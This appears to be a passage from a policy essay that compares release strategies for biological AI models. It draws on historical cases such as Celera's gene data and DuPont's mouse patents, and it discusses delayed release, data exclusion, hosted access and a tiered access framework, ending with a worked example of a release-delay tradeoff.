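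Celera's rights resemble a release delay for model weights, since they covered digital information, favoured academics and had a known end. But closed weights should hold back research less than Celera's rights did, because a gene has no substitute, while a scientist without AlphaFold 3 could use Boltz-1 and lose some accuracy. However, Celera let everyone read the whole sequence, while users of a closed model see only its outputs.

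### Mice with strings attached

The second experiment concerns laboratory mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering them, Cre-lox and Onco. Scientists needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to replace these requirements with a one-page form. Nothing changed for mice made by other methods.

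*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) linked 2,171 kinds of mice to the papers that first described them, and counted later citations to those papers as a sign of use. The agreements covered 130 of these mice. After a two-year allowance for publishing delays, citations to the papers on those 130 rose by 30% compared with the others, and the effect grew with time.

Most of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had was too small to distinguish from chance. The new papers also covered more new topics. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the final version of the study, found that scientists did not create fewer new mice after the agreements, although weaker rights could have discouraged inventors.

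The study covers two kinds of mice that were restricted in different ways. Before the agreements, scientists could hardly get Cre-lox mice. They could get Onco mice from a non-profit laboratory, but needed further licences if their work moved towards applications. Opening up the Cre-lox mice more than doubled citations in basic research journals but did not change citations in applied ones. With the Onco mice, applied citations rose by 57% and basic ones did not change.

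Closed weights are like the Cre-lox mice, and weights with a non-commercial licence are like the Onco mice. If the comparison holds, a non-commercial licence preserves most basic research but loses some applied work. However, the evidence covers only 28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco mice, and a mouse is harder to replace than most models. Laboratories can also pay per query to use a hosted model, but had no similar way to use the mice.

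### Release for non-commercial use

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should choose among several degrees of openness, based on the risk a model has been shown to pose. A non-commercial licence is near the open end of that range, but it protects profit more than safety. DeepMind's form does ask for an institution's name and website, which would stop a casual applicant. Beyond the form, the company relies on its terms and its ability to trace a leaked file.

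The protection lasts until someone publishes a model that companies may use. Boltz-1 came out the same month as AlphaFold 3's weights but was less accurate, so Isomorphic kept part of its commercial advantage while academics had the full model.

Scientists who work with companies lose most from restricted release. AlphaFold 3's ban on training similar models also stops academics from using it to improve an open competitor. Restricted weights can also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did, although a traceable file may deter the person who signed for it from sharing it.

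### Release after a delay

A developer can keep the weights closed for a fixed time and then publish them. It keeps its lead until that date or until an open rival catches up, whichever comes first. Scientists eventually get the weights, but Williams's results suggest that they don't simply make up the lost time. The loss should be smaller if they can use the model on a website in the meantime.

The main weakness of a promise to release weights later is that outsiders may be unable to enforce it. Bryce Johnson complained in Undark that DeepMind made its promise in a social media post with vague details. The company kept the promise only for academics, so a start-up that had waited the six months did not get the weights. A developer could make its promise more believable by publishing the release date and licence with the paper, or by leaving the weights with an independent body with instructions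 to release them.

### Leaving out the dangerous part

Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute published in 2025, is open to everyone. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be poor at designing them. This does not protect a developer's commercial lead, because rivals can still download the model. It also means that scientists who work on vaccines or emerging viruses lose the capability they need most, which is modeling these viruses.

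Leaving data out of training protects only as long as that data is hard to get. Many viral genomes are in public databases, so a skilled person with enough computing power can fine-tune the open weights on them, which costs far less than training the model from scratch. Leaving data out should work better for unpublished laboratory results, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) treats new experimental data as a reason to put a model in a higher risk category, because such data is scarce.

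DeepMind withheld parts of AlphaMissense but published the source code, so other scientists could check the method and rebuild the model. Johnson described rebuilding it as slow and expensive but possible. Withholding weights while publishing code protects a developer's lead much better for a large model than for a small one. For a specialised model that costs under a million dollars to train, the code and data are nearly as useful to a well-funded group as the weights.

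### Hosted access with fine-tuning

A developer can host its model and let outsiders fine-tune it without seeing the weights. That would meet part of the demand for adapting models, provided users are allowed to upload their data.

Hosting a model can even widen access to it. Carter and Butchello point out that a downloaded model is little use to a biologist who has no programmer and no suitable computer. The host can also watch for unusual activity, such as a sudden surge in requests or a request for designs based on a dangerous pathogen, and then check who is asking.

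In return for access to a hosted model, scientists accept the host's limits. Google DeepMind's public AlphaFold 3 server, for example, still handles fewer ligands than the downloadable version. Scientists also face the usual drawbacks of a closed model, such as versions that change or disappear.

The protection can last as long as the developer runs the service and keeps the weights secure, but rivals can still distil the model. A user could also teach the model something dangerous by fine-tuning it, so the host has to check the training data as well as the questions.

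### Approved users

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for NTI after interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It sorts biological models into four levels of risk and sets stricter conditions for downloading a model than for using it on a server:

| Risk | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | anyone | anyone |
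| 2, low | learns from a wide range of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | people with a confirmed identity and affiliation | anyone |
| 3, medium | designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | people who also have a reason to use it | people with a confirmed identity and affiliation |
| 4, high | learns from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on variants | people with a specific, documented project | people who also have a reason to use it |

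At level 2 the developer could ask only for an institutional email address. At level 3 it might hold a video call and look up the applicant's publications, and at level 4 it would ask for grant documents or speak to a colleague who knows the project.

Under this scheme, a structure-prediction model like AlphaFold 3 would probably belong at level 1, where anyone may have the weights. Its restrictions would then need a commercial justification. Evo 2 looks more like the example at level 2, so it would be released with slightly more control than the Arc Institute chose.

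Checks like these favour well-known institutions. Several of the people interviewed worried about scientists at new or poor organisations, particularly in developing countries, who may have a good reason to use a model but lack an impressive website to support their request. The checks also need staff. A university group that loses its programmer every two years may not be able to run them, so Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms. At levels 3 and 4 they would forbid users to share a model, but a licence alone can't stop someone who has the file from sharing it.

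OpenAI already runs a scheme of this kind for its biology model, GPT-Rosalind. According to NTI, an add-on connects the model to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The early partners are mostly large companies, though they include the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation. A small laboratory has no guarantee of approval. The scheme protects OpenAI's business as well as the public, so an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI refused an applicant for safety or commercial reasons.

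Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted cyber security partners, through Project Glasswing. Reports of unauthorised access followed within days of the announcement. The programme was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had the model, so even brief unauthorised access mattered. Anthropic can at least close an account. The White House also asked the company not to widen access, so scientists waiting for a restricted model may need the government's approval as well as the developer's.

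### A delay matched to the lag

Suppose an invented company launches a closed model for designing proteins and expects an open equivalent in four months. It earns an extra $10 million for each month that it has the capability to itself. The model could also help someone design a toxin, and defences against that will take 12 months from the launch. If *D* is the company's release delay, *L* the lag and *P* the time defenders need, all in months, then for delays and lags shorter than *P*

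exclusivity given up = max(0, *L* − *D*)

time exposed = *P* − min(*D*, *L*).

| Company publishes after | Exclusivity given up | Profit given up | Time exposed before defences are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | $40 million | 12 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | $20 million | 10 months |
| 4 months | none | none | 8 months |
| 8 months | none | none | 8 months |

A company that releases its weights after four months loses no exclusivity, because a rival's open equivalent is already available. Scientists can then test and build on the model behind the company's published results, instead of only the rival's version. Waiting another four months would add nothing to profit or safety, since attackers could already use the rival's model.

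The company may misjudge how long an open equivalent will take. If it takes ten months, publishing after four costs the company $60 million and gives attackers the model six months sooner.

A company can avoid the guess by promising to publish the weights as soon as an open model matches its closed one on a named test. It then keeps its full lead and is never the first to make the dangerous capability public. But scientists wait the whole ten months, and defenders who need 12 months are still two months short. If the defences took five years, people would be exposed for more than four of them.
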